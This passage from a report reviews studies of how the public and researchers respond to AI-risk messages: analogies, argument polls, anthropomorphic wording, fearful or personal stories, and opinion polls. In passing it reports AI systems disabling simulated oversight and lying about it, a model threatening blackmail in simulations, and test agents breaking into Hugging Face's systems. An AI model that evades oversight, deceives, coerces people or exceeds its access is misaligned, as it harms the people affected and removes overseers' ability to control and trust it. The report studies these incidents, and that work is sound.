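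Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, is closer to what Leong had in mind, but its effect is harder to predict. People who enjoy thinking are more likely to do the matching that an analogy requires and so understand it, but they are also more likely to notice where it fails. People who don't enjoy it may skip the matching and pick up only the feeling, such as dread of the aliens. The two groups could then end up equally worried for different reasons. A study that measured only worry would show no interaction, even though only one group had learned something about AI. A test of Leong's prediction would therefore need to measure understanding and agreement separately.

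The pattern Leong would predict appeared in the first of Hartman's toll-booth experiments but not in the second, which is a reason not to rely on any one interaction. Hartman measured political knowledge, which isn't a reasoning style, and interactions are harder to detect than average effects. The average effect of metaphor in the political experiments was small, so a difference in that effect between two kinds of people could easily be too small for a sample of 130 or 140 to show reliably.

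Overall, there is only weak evidence that analogies especially suit people who find abstraction hard. There is better evidence that people rely on a metaphor when it meets a need they feel, which could be true of anyone.

### Machine-learning researchers as readers

If abstract thinkers can do without comparisons, specialists should be a good audience for abstract argument. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 researchers, randomly chosen from researchers who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

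The readers preferred technical material by fellow researchers. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, came first. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk came last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra, though both were popular among people already worried about AI. In their comments, the readers criticized philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

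So a group with plenty of practice in abstract reasoning disliked one kind of it and asked for something closer to experience. Their complaint is somewhat like the villager's reply about the bears, because both wanted to hear from someone who had seen the thing, or at least someone they had reason to trust.

The study supports only limited conclusions, because all the researchers went through the material in the same order, with the authors' names visible, and the texts differed in subject as well as style. The top two scores for liking were 5.7 and 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap of that size would occur by chance about 29% of the time if readers liked the two equally. Readers of the LessWrong version of the post objected that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts made no explicit claim about existential risk, so a sceptic would find little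 in them to reject. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish them and carry on as before. Another proposed repeating the study with the authors' names switched, to see how much of the ranking came from status.

Laboratory evidence now supports some of what these researchers called speculative in 2022. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it. A specialist who wanted data in 2022 might therefore respond differently to the same argument today.

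### When the comparison is the hard part

Leong's argument also assumes that an analogy is easier to follow than the abstract argument it replaces, but in one of Luria's interviews it wasn't. His team showed Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant, drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and wanted him to say that the log didn't belong because it wasn't a tool. Rakmat said they all belonged, since a saw needs something to cut. The interviewer tried to explain the task by comparing it to a group of three adults and a child, where the child clearly doesn't belong. Rakmat replied that the boy must stay, because the men were working and he could fetch things for them.

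He understood the source of the analogy but didn't reduce it to the one relation the interviewer wanted, in which three things share a category and the fourth falls outside it. To do that, he would have needed to know already what kind of sorting the interviewer meant, which the analogy was supposed to teach him.

Something similar can happen with AI. Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who collect and test arguments about AI risk, wrote a short summary of the gorilla argument that used orangutans instead. They asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The LessWrong user who had posted the simplified explanations found the question needlessly abstract. Listeners have to imagine that orangutans invented humans and judge the invention from the orangutans' point of view. Then they have to put humans in the orangutans' place and AI in the humans' place. They can easily lose track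 of the comparison because humans appear on both sides in different roles.

One commenter preferred the original question because it pointed directly to what people are doing now, inventing something that may become far more powerful than they are. Another predicted that people who aren't used to thought experiments would just say, "This is a silly question, orangutans cannot invent humans!" but thought they would follow the point if the speaker explained it in several steps. That fits the distant-planet experiment, in which adults without schooling reasoned well once they knew what sort of question they were answering.

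The LessWrong user's own version leaves out the invention. The user points out that chimpanzees are stronger than humans but that humans can still destroy their habitat or put them in zoos, then asks whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists. These claims are true and easy to picture, so the listener has less to imagine. But the simpler version omits that people are building AI themselves, which is both the most alarming part of the original question and the main reason to doubt the comparison. Russell keeps this part in *Human Compatible* by saying that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally created the human line, then asking how the gorillas feel about that now.

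A third commenter also called the orangutan question silly, but for a different reason. Orangutans did not invent humans, and this commenter thought AI training was so unlike human evolution that the comparison gave practically no evidence about AI. Breaking the question into smaller steps would not have helped, because this commenter had followed the whole analogy and rejected it.

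## Experiments on AI risk arguments and wording

Experiments on AI risk messages have mostly compared whole arguments or articles, so they can't separate the effect of an analogy from that of the rest of the text. The results still show roughly how much a short text changes people's views on AI risk, and some show how easily a test can go wrong.

### Ten arguments and a text about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested ten arguments for AI risk on members of the American public. They report the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, where they call the poll "small and scrappy". About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one argument or a control text, rated how compelling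 it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. Grace and Young introduced the control text, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. People's estimates were fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3% on average (presumably percentage points), and even this small rise might be due to chance. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split as uneven as 100 to 75 would still occur about 6% of the time.

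Only one of the ten arguments depends on a comparison, judging by the summaries in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The table uses Grace and Young's rough groups, from the arguments that raised estimates most to the one that did worst.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | Main claim | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | People whom AI makes much more powerful may choose a future that others find catastrophic | Literal |
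| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI will help more people develop other dangerous technologies, and faster | Literal |
| Highest | Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | Literal |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, and AI will be like a species with abilities superior to ours | Analogical |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will have goals at odds with human welfare and the competence to achieve them | Literal |
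| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Literal |
| Low | Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work, which makes harmful surprises more likely | Literal |
| Low | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can end badly for everyone | Literal, with a passing mention of nuclear weapons |
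| Low | Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects bring large risks | Literal |
| Low | Control | AI may contribute a lot to music | Literal |
| Lowest | Expert opinion | Experts often put the chance of such a catastrophe at up to about 5% | Literal |

The analogy came below three literal arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, but in the same group as two literal arguments about AI systems taking control. Of those two, the fairest comparison is the one about competent agents, which also concludes that AI will be in charge because it is more capable. People seem to have responded more to what each argument was about than to whether it was literal or an analogy. Ambitious people and dangerous weapons are familiar enough to imagine without an analogy.

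I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking. With 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people read each one. At the overall rates, about nine of them would raise their estimate and seven would lower it, so a few unusual answers could move an argument from one group to another. The analogy was also rather dry. Its summary mentions only "other animal species", although the orangutan question appears next to it on the AI Impacts wiki. None of the ten summaries describes a particular incident, so the polls can't show whether a concrete case about AI would have done better than the analogy.

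A commenter pointed out that the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, which may explain the result for expert opinion. Someone who had started at 11% or 24% would have good reason to lower their estimate. The argument might work better with people who start near zero, or if the speaker gives reasons instead of a number.

### What the music text reveals

People rated the control text as more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments. Some may have been judging whether the text was true. AI probably will contribute a lot to music, so a reader could sensibly call the argument compelling without thinking that it had anything to do with extinction. Others may have trusted the introduction, which described the text as being about a threat, or may not have been paying attention.

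A high rating doesn't show that an argument convinced people of the danger. If Grace and Young had left out the control, a text about music, the ratings would have looked like mild public approval of every argument. Changes in people's risk estimates are somewhat better evidence, since the music text ranked third from the bottom on that measure, but two of the real arguments still did worse. Individual answers could also be hard to interpret. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

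The way people gave their answers also affected their estimates. They changed their estimates more often, in both directions, when they used a slider, and Grace suggests this was because they couldn't hit the same number twice. Their initial estimates were much lower when they chose from buttons showing ranges, possibly because two of the buttons, "less than 1%" and "1–5%", made low answers seem more acceptable. A communicator who reads that a message raised concern by two or three points should ask how people gave their answers and what happened in a control group.

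In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. After they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. These were separate rounds and the first was tiny, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Still, it suggests that how well an argument stands up to objections may matter more in a public debate than its effect on someone who hears it without them. One objection to the second species argument was itself a comparison, that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them, and it works in the same way as Barnett's golden retriever.

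### Describing AI in human terms

A single verb can also imply a comparison. Writing that a language model "thinks" or "decides" likens it to a person, and critics say this wording gives readers a false idea of what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on Americans with no background in computer science in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*.

Participants read a packet of seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about language models, and others about the recommendation systems that companies like Netflix use to suggest films. Each packet had two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible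 when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test, which left 815 people. Of these, 97 had read a separate packet of warnings about AI.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the answers are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence of no meaningful effect from a lack of evidence either way.

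For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven measures. It was inconclusive on loss of control, the measure closest to existential risk.

About 350 people read each kind of wording, so the experiment could detect a moderate effect but not one as small as Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical words (d = 0.04). The two findings are consistent, and they suggest that a speaker who says "the model wants" in a single talk probably does little harm, though Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure over years might do more. Neither finding is much evidence about the chimpanzee analogy, because the verb "thinks" doesn't give the reader a new reason to believe that AI is dangerous.

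### The packet of warnings

The 97 people who read the warnings changed their minds more clearly. Their packet had excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an account by the AI company Anthropic of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They answered the same question before and after reading, so this result is hard to dismiss.

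Their confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but the questions differed between the two questionnaires. In the first, for example, they were asked whether testing can eliminate flaws, and in the second, whether it can prevent unexpected outcomes. Someone could have given a lower answer the second time without becoming less confident.

The questions about loss of control had changed even more. Before reading, participants considered whether people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they considered whether people might be unable to turn it off, a stronger claim and so easier to reject. Average agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 on a five-point scale after the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 after the other packets. Hou and colleagues found the change after the warnings inconclusive. Since everyone answered the same second set of questions,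 comparing the groups is fairer than comparing before with after. The comparison between groups suggests that the warnings did raise this concern, at least relative to the articles about recommendation systems.

The packet included the claim that AI may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons. The experiment can't show whether this comparison helped, because the same readers also read a famous scientist's testimony and a concrete case of an AI blackmailing someone. Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to the substance of a text than to its wording. That seems right for this kind of wording, but an analogy used as an argument is partly substance.

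### Frightening and hopeful articles

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran some of the earlier tests in 2023. According to its *Paper Summary*, ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people each saw a news article or video about the danger of AI, including warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

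This is a much larger rise than in the AI Impacts polls, and a full article or video may well be more persuasive than a few lines of text. However, there was no control group, and people who have just read or watched a warning can guess which way the researchers expect their answer to move. The Observatory also reported that awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. It counted people who ranked AI lower as showing no effect, so random changes could only raise the total. The same rule would have counted an effect in 20% of people in the main AI Impacts round and ignored the 15% who moved the other way.

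Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, tested the effect of an article's tone in an experiment on 1,200 Americans, with a control group. All three articles explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised people's sense of existential risk the most. It increased the share who called the risk extremely high from 2% in the control group to 9%, and cut the share who called it extremely low to a third. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles. But readers found it less credible, which limited its effect on their sense of risk. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them, although average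 support was highest among readers of the hopeful one. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. The fearful and hopeful articles made people slightly more willing to read and talk about AI risk.

A campaigner for regulation may therefore not need the most frightening comparison. But Johanna urges caution because she tested many outcomes without firm predictions and used only one article for each tone. The hopeful article also described remedies that the fearful one left out, so its effect on support for regulation may have come from that information rather than the tone.

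A larger experiment in May 2024 tested mock news articles of about 400 words on 3,165 Americans. An article about AI's risks to things like jobs, schooling and privacy lowered people's opinion of AI's future effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a control group that read only a definition of AI. A matching article about AI's benefits raised that opinion by half as much. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article didn't reduce it. Both articles made several points at once, so the experiment can't show which points changed people's minds.

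Very short messages seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 59% of people who read a hopeful "social progress" sentence supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read a "Pandora's box" sentence and 58% of those who read neither. Despite its name, the "Pandora's box" sentence was literal, saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference. This is weak evidence against the fear that any reminder of Hollywood will change how people think about AI, though most participants had probably already seen such images many times.

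### The missing comparison

A search found no experiment that gave people the same AI risk argument with and without an analogy, though one may exist. The closest match is a set of surveys about bias in AI by the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate social issues. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the surveys, which ran from July 2022 to March 2023 and had 7,867 American adults read either a short message or nothing. Some messages said that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases. Others made literal points, for instance that people choose the data and interpret the results.

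Both kinds of message improved understanding on some measures. But the researchers compared each message with no message, so the results don't show whether "amplifies" works better than "increases". The basic echo message raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75% compared with the group that read nothing. A version that added a point about powerful people controlling AI raised it by 6.50%. Both versions used the same metaphor, so the additional 4.75% presumably came from the point about power, or from chance.

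FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises speakers to say that AI "acts like an amplifier" and "turns up the volume" on bias. The surveys used only the verb "amplify", not this fuller comparison. The researchers tried a full amplifier analogy in short interviews, but those don't show that it works better than a literal explanation.

### A test that could settle it

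An experiment could follow the basic design of the climate study by van der Linden and colleagues, in which everyone read the same literal sentence and some also read a comparison. Participants would first read a shared paragraph explaining that an AI system can learn the wrong lesson in training, and that the mistake may show up only when its circumstances change. They would then read one of four second paragraphs of equal length, while a control group would read about an unrelated subject.

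| Group | Second paragraph |
|---|---|
| Plain | The same reasoning again, in general terms |
| AI example | An agent learns to collect a coin, then goes to the old place after researchers move the coin |
| Analogy | A dog keeps running to the cupboard where its treats used to be |
| Limited analogy | The same dog, with a sentence on how AI differs from a dog |

If the coin version and the dog version beat the plain version by the same amount, people need something to picture but not an analogy, and the unstated step in Chris Leong's argument is wrong. If the dog version clearly beats the coin version, his argument is much stronger.

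Researchers would need several sets of texts making different points, because a result from one set might apply only to the dog comparison. Some sets should include frightening comparisons of the kind speakers use in practice. For example, one could pair a chimpanzee raised at home with the chatbot that threatened a user. Before the experiment, other readers should say what each text claims and how alarming it is. This would catch problems like the one in Hartman's toll-booth study, where the metaphorical version made a stronger accusation than the literal one.

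The questions should cover all four disputed claims, and participants should also restate the argument in their own words. FrameWorks Institute already uses some statements suitable for detecting false beliefs, such as "AI can feel emotions just like humans". The study would begin with a short test of cognitive reflection. Near the end, everyone would read an objection and answer the questions again, because one-sided texts probably make every argument look stronger than it is. A month later, participants would answer a few of the questions once more to test whether the analogy had helped anyone remember the point.

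Such an experiment would have to be large. If an analogy has the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical messages (d = 0.11), researchers need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Leong's claim about abstract thinkers is harder to test because it concerns a difference between two effects. If the analogy has an effect of 0.16 on the less reflective half of the audience and 0.06 on the other half, detecting that difference would take about 6,300 people in each group, or roughly 12,500 to compare just the analogy and the AI example. Each text would need about 140 times as many readers as in the main AI Impacts round, but the total would be only about a quarter of the 51,224 people who took part in the climate study.

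## Experiments on concrete harms and stories about AI

A speaker can be concrete without an analogy by describing a harm that AI has caused or might cause. Researchers have tested such messages in several experiments, though none of those below compared one with an analogy. Some experiments changed the subject of the message, for instance from extinction to jobs, while others changed only how they presented it.

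### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

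Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last overall. The abstract's claim that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is too strong, because it was second worst in some groups and fourth of the six among 18–24-year-olds.

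The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI, as the Centre's *From catastrophic to concrete* also states. They take catastrophic risks seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its June 2025 surveys, and the paper presents the message test as validation of a strategy based on them. Such a team could easily write better messages for themes it already considers promising than for others.

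Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could make a whole theme look weak. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" greatly lowered the score for mental health. People chose the theme's other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The existential-risk messages may have had a similar problem, or people may not want to hear about extinction.

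Making people choose has an advantage over asking for ratings, because respondents can't call everything compelling, as many did with the music text in the AI Impacts polls. But some theme has to come last even if every message persuades people. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure opinions before and after, so the extinction messages may still have made people more worried. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore not produce the most letters to representatives.

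Another difficulty for someone trying to explain existential risk is that the six themes make different claims. The result doesn't show how to explain why people might lose control of AI, though it may be a good reason to campaign about jobs. The AI Impacts ranking also put some familiar human dangers ahead of machines taking control.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, but admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any applies to AI. Some of these explanations fit their own results poorly.

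One explanation is that people avoid reminders of death and play down or reject messages that contain them. If so, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, yet they scored higher than messages about inequality and mental health. The researchers suggest that worries about global security raised the scores of the weapons messages. That is plausible, but it would mean that fear made people more receptive, which is roughly the opposite of avoidance. They also report a surge in Google searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. The searches don't refute the explanation, which mainly concerns people's own deaths, but they show that a subject involving death can still attract attention.

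Another explanation is that people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI seem unrealistic to them. This could well make a long scenario about AI improving itself hard to believe. Its effect on a short message is less clear, since a listener can reject the idea that AI might kill everyone without thinking about growth rates. To test this, researchers would have to compare a warning that depends on accelerating progress with one that doesn't.

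The third explanation is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. This fits the success of the jobs and children themes best. But respondents aged 65 and over with adult children were among those most drawn to both themes, though many of them must be retired, and the children theme ranked second among people without children. The researchers reply, in effect, that older people worry about their grandchildren. If that worry counts, however, the explanation should also predict engagement with extinction, which would kill their grandchildren.

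A simpler possibility is that people find a danger compelling when they think it is likely. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, compared with 33% for human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If the pattern was similar in 2025, it would explain much of the ranking without assuming that people are especially reluctant to think about death. Speakers would then need to give reasons to believe in the risk, because making it feel more personal wouldn't be enough.

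The researchers also discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they say affected public opinion on nuclear weapons. They argue that viewers could relate to nuclear war because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and because many millions still remembered the Second World War. If they are right, a serious AI incident might make warnings about extinction easier to accept.

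Their strategy is to start with present harms and then steer public pressure towards rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety testing before release and independent audits. They accept that this might fail. A campaign about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead only to age limits on chatbots.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics of existential-risk campaigns worry that dramatic talk about extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits, according to the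 university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This matches the Seismic test's result on what people care about most. A warning about catastrophe can evidently raise concern even among people who worry more about other things, which the Seismic test couldn't show.

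The experiments measured what individuals worry about after reading headlines, but a government or charity might behave differently because its budget is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the wider argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate problems largely unsupported, because attention to those problems has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside discussion of extinction. However, attention to both could have grown because AI itself became more important, so this doesn't rule out that one sometimes draws attention away from the other.

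The Seismic strategy depends on influence in the other direction, with worry about present harms leading to worry about catastrophe. If the two worries are largely separate, as the Zurich result suggests, people who join a campaign about jobs may not become more worried about losing control of AI. Campaigners would then have to connect the two for them, with an argument, a story or perhaps an analogy.

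### One victim or many

Another experiment varied only how a text presented a given danger. The researchers chose several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people), harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, they wrote one short text that followed a single victim and another that described the scale of the problem with statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

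Both kinds of text raised concern, but those about a single victim raised significantly more. Participants also found those texts more vivid, which explained the difference in the researchers' analysis. That explanation is less certain, because the researchers measured how vivid each text seemed but didn't vary vividness separately. The texts about one victim may also have been sadder or easier to follow.

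This is a fairer test of concreteness than the Seismic one, and it somewhat supports the idea that people need something to picture. The most compelling text, about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one set in an imagined future. So an invented story about AI can work at least as well as stories based on real news, which weakens Chris Leong's argument that a speaker without real incidents has to rely on comparisons.

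A nerve agent is a fairly easy case, however, because everyone knows that poison kills and readers only have to accept that AI could help somebody make it. A story about losing control of AI also has to make it believable that a system would pursue something its makers didn't intend and that they couldn't stop it. Describing one victim's suffering doesn't explain either point. The experiment measured readers' concern, not their understanding, so it can't show whether they understood better how AI might cause harm or came to overestimate how often it does.

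The therapist line, also a personal story, did badly in the Seismic test, but this is weak evidence against longer personal stories. The line was a single sentence with hardly any events in it, and it was tested against plain statements about jobs and children.

### Emails to legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI policy lab at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral expert information and a fact sheet, and a control email gave only background about the think tank and a link to its website.

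Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it. Narratives got 30% more engagement than the control email and about as much as expert information. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to a narrative. Within each party, engagement was similar whether the email was about economic competition or social and ethical harm.

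The result is valuable because it comes from real politicians with other demands on their time. But a click doesn't show that a legislator agreed with the message or later voted differently, and in some offices an assistant may have clicked instead. The control email also contained very little about AI, so the 30% may partly reflect interest in AI policy rather than in stories. The comparison between narratives and expert information is more useful, and neither did better than the other.

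Schiff and Schiff also use "narrative" more broadly than this report does. One of their narratives was about the wrongful arrest of a particular man, but another was about growing competition between the United States and China, which is a theme. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a story about one person would do by itself. It also took place before ChatGPT, and at that time legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were significantly more likely to respond. An email about AI would now have to compete with many more for legislators' attention.

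### A story about the reader's own life

Readers of a story about Robert Williams still have to work out how it relates to them. *The As-If Machine*, an October 2026 preprint by Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, describes a program meant to remove that step. It helps people write a story in which a distant risk affects their own lives. The participant first answers questions about their circumstances. An AI model uses the answers to write an opening, predict how the event would affect this person and outline a plot. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, and whenever they pause, the AI suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

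In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to the grants that train specialists. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a day when a cyberattack on satellites disrupted ordinary services. Neither experiment was about AI risk. The researchers compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same general subject, and with people who used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the program's advantage in standard deviations.

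| Outcome | Subject | Compared with the expert-written story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the risk feels | Satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes to policy | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10, not clearly different from zero |
| Attitudes to policy | Satellite attack | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Even the smallest advantage in closeness, 0.36, is large compared with the 0.11 that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical messages.

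Some of the effect on closeness may come from the questions used to measure it. For example, participants rated whether they could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally, and those who used the program had just spent six minutes imagining that. The expert-written story in the first experiment was also about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, so it showed the benefits of science rather than the harm cuts can do. The texts in the second experiment were better matched, because both described the effects of an attack on everyday life, and the advantage in closeness was almost the same.

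The effects on attitudes were much less consistent. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer views about science funding than about satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology was a better predictor of people's attitudes to it. In the first experiment, the program also changed the attitudes of people who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect on the rest. The researchers didn't vary how settled people's views were, so other differences between the experiments might explain the inconsistency.

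If their explanation is right, such stories may now have less effect on people's views of AI risk than they would have had a few years ago. AI gets a lot of news coverage, and opinion about it differs by party. In the poll by ABC News and its partners, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction from AI, compared with 24% of Republicans.

Vivid details helped some participants but gave others something specific to disbelieve, such as the 14-month wait. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and a story about extinction would presumably get that response more often. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. Someone could likewise write a gripping account of an AI system locking them out of their bank without learning why its developers had failed to control it.

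Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the effects only immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long they last. They also warn that the same program could make an invented risk feel as close as a real one. A critic who thinks analogies mislead people should therefore worry at least as much about personalised stories, even though these are literal.

### Opinion after the break-in at Hugging Face

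In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 July, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the break-in and described it as an unprecedented incident. The break-in gave people who explain AI risk a concrete, literal example of a kind they previously had to invent or take from laboratory tests. A search found no poll that asked whether it had changed people's minds, but several pollsters asked about AI in the following months.

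The clearest comparison suggests little change. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. But the question is about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The margin of error was 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The August poll also came after OpenAI's acknowledgement, so the rise can't be a simple before-and-after effect of the news.

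YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, describes a stronger trend. But concern had been growing long before the summer. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports a Pew Research finding that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. A rise in concern between spring and September may just be part of this longer trend.

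Other events also make the break-in's effect hard to isolate. In September a researcher publicly left Anthropic because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Communicators would like to know whether warnings from insiders influence people more than incidents like the break-in do, but national polls taken after both can't separate their effects.

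The polls do show which dangers people found credible after the incident. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 40 points more than saw a high risk of extinction. The gap isn't surprising, because hacking had just been in the news and the question also covers criminals who use AI as a tool. But it suggests that many people can accept a concrete danger without accepting the existential one. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same order in mid-September.

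Yet 73% of people in the Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more than twice the 33% who called extinction a high risk in the other poll. These answers are compatible, since people can reasonably worry about a disaster they think unlikely. Campaigners who say the public already accepts the case for existential risk could quote the 73%, and sceptics could quote the 33% against them.

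## Surveys of the comparisons already in use

Pollsters often ask people how worried they are about AI, but rarely what they think it resembles. Chris Leong's defence of analogies assumed that many listeners already think of AI as a child or a tool, so a speaker's comparison has to compete with theirs. A large American survey shows roughly how common such comparisons are.

### What Americans think AI is like

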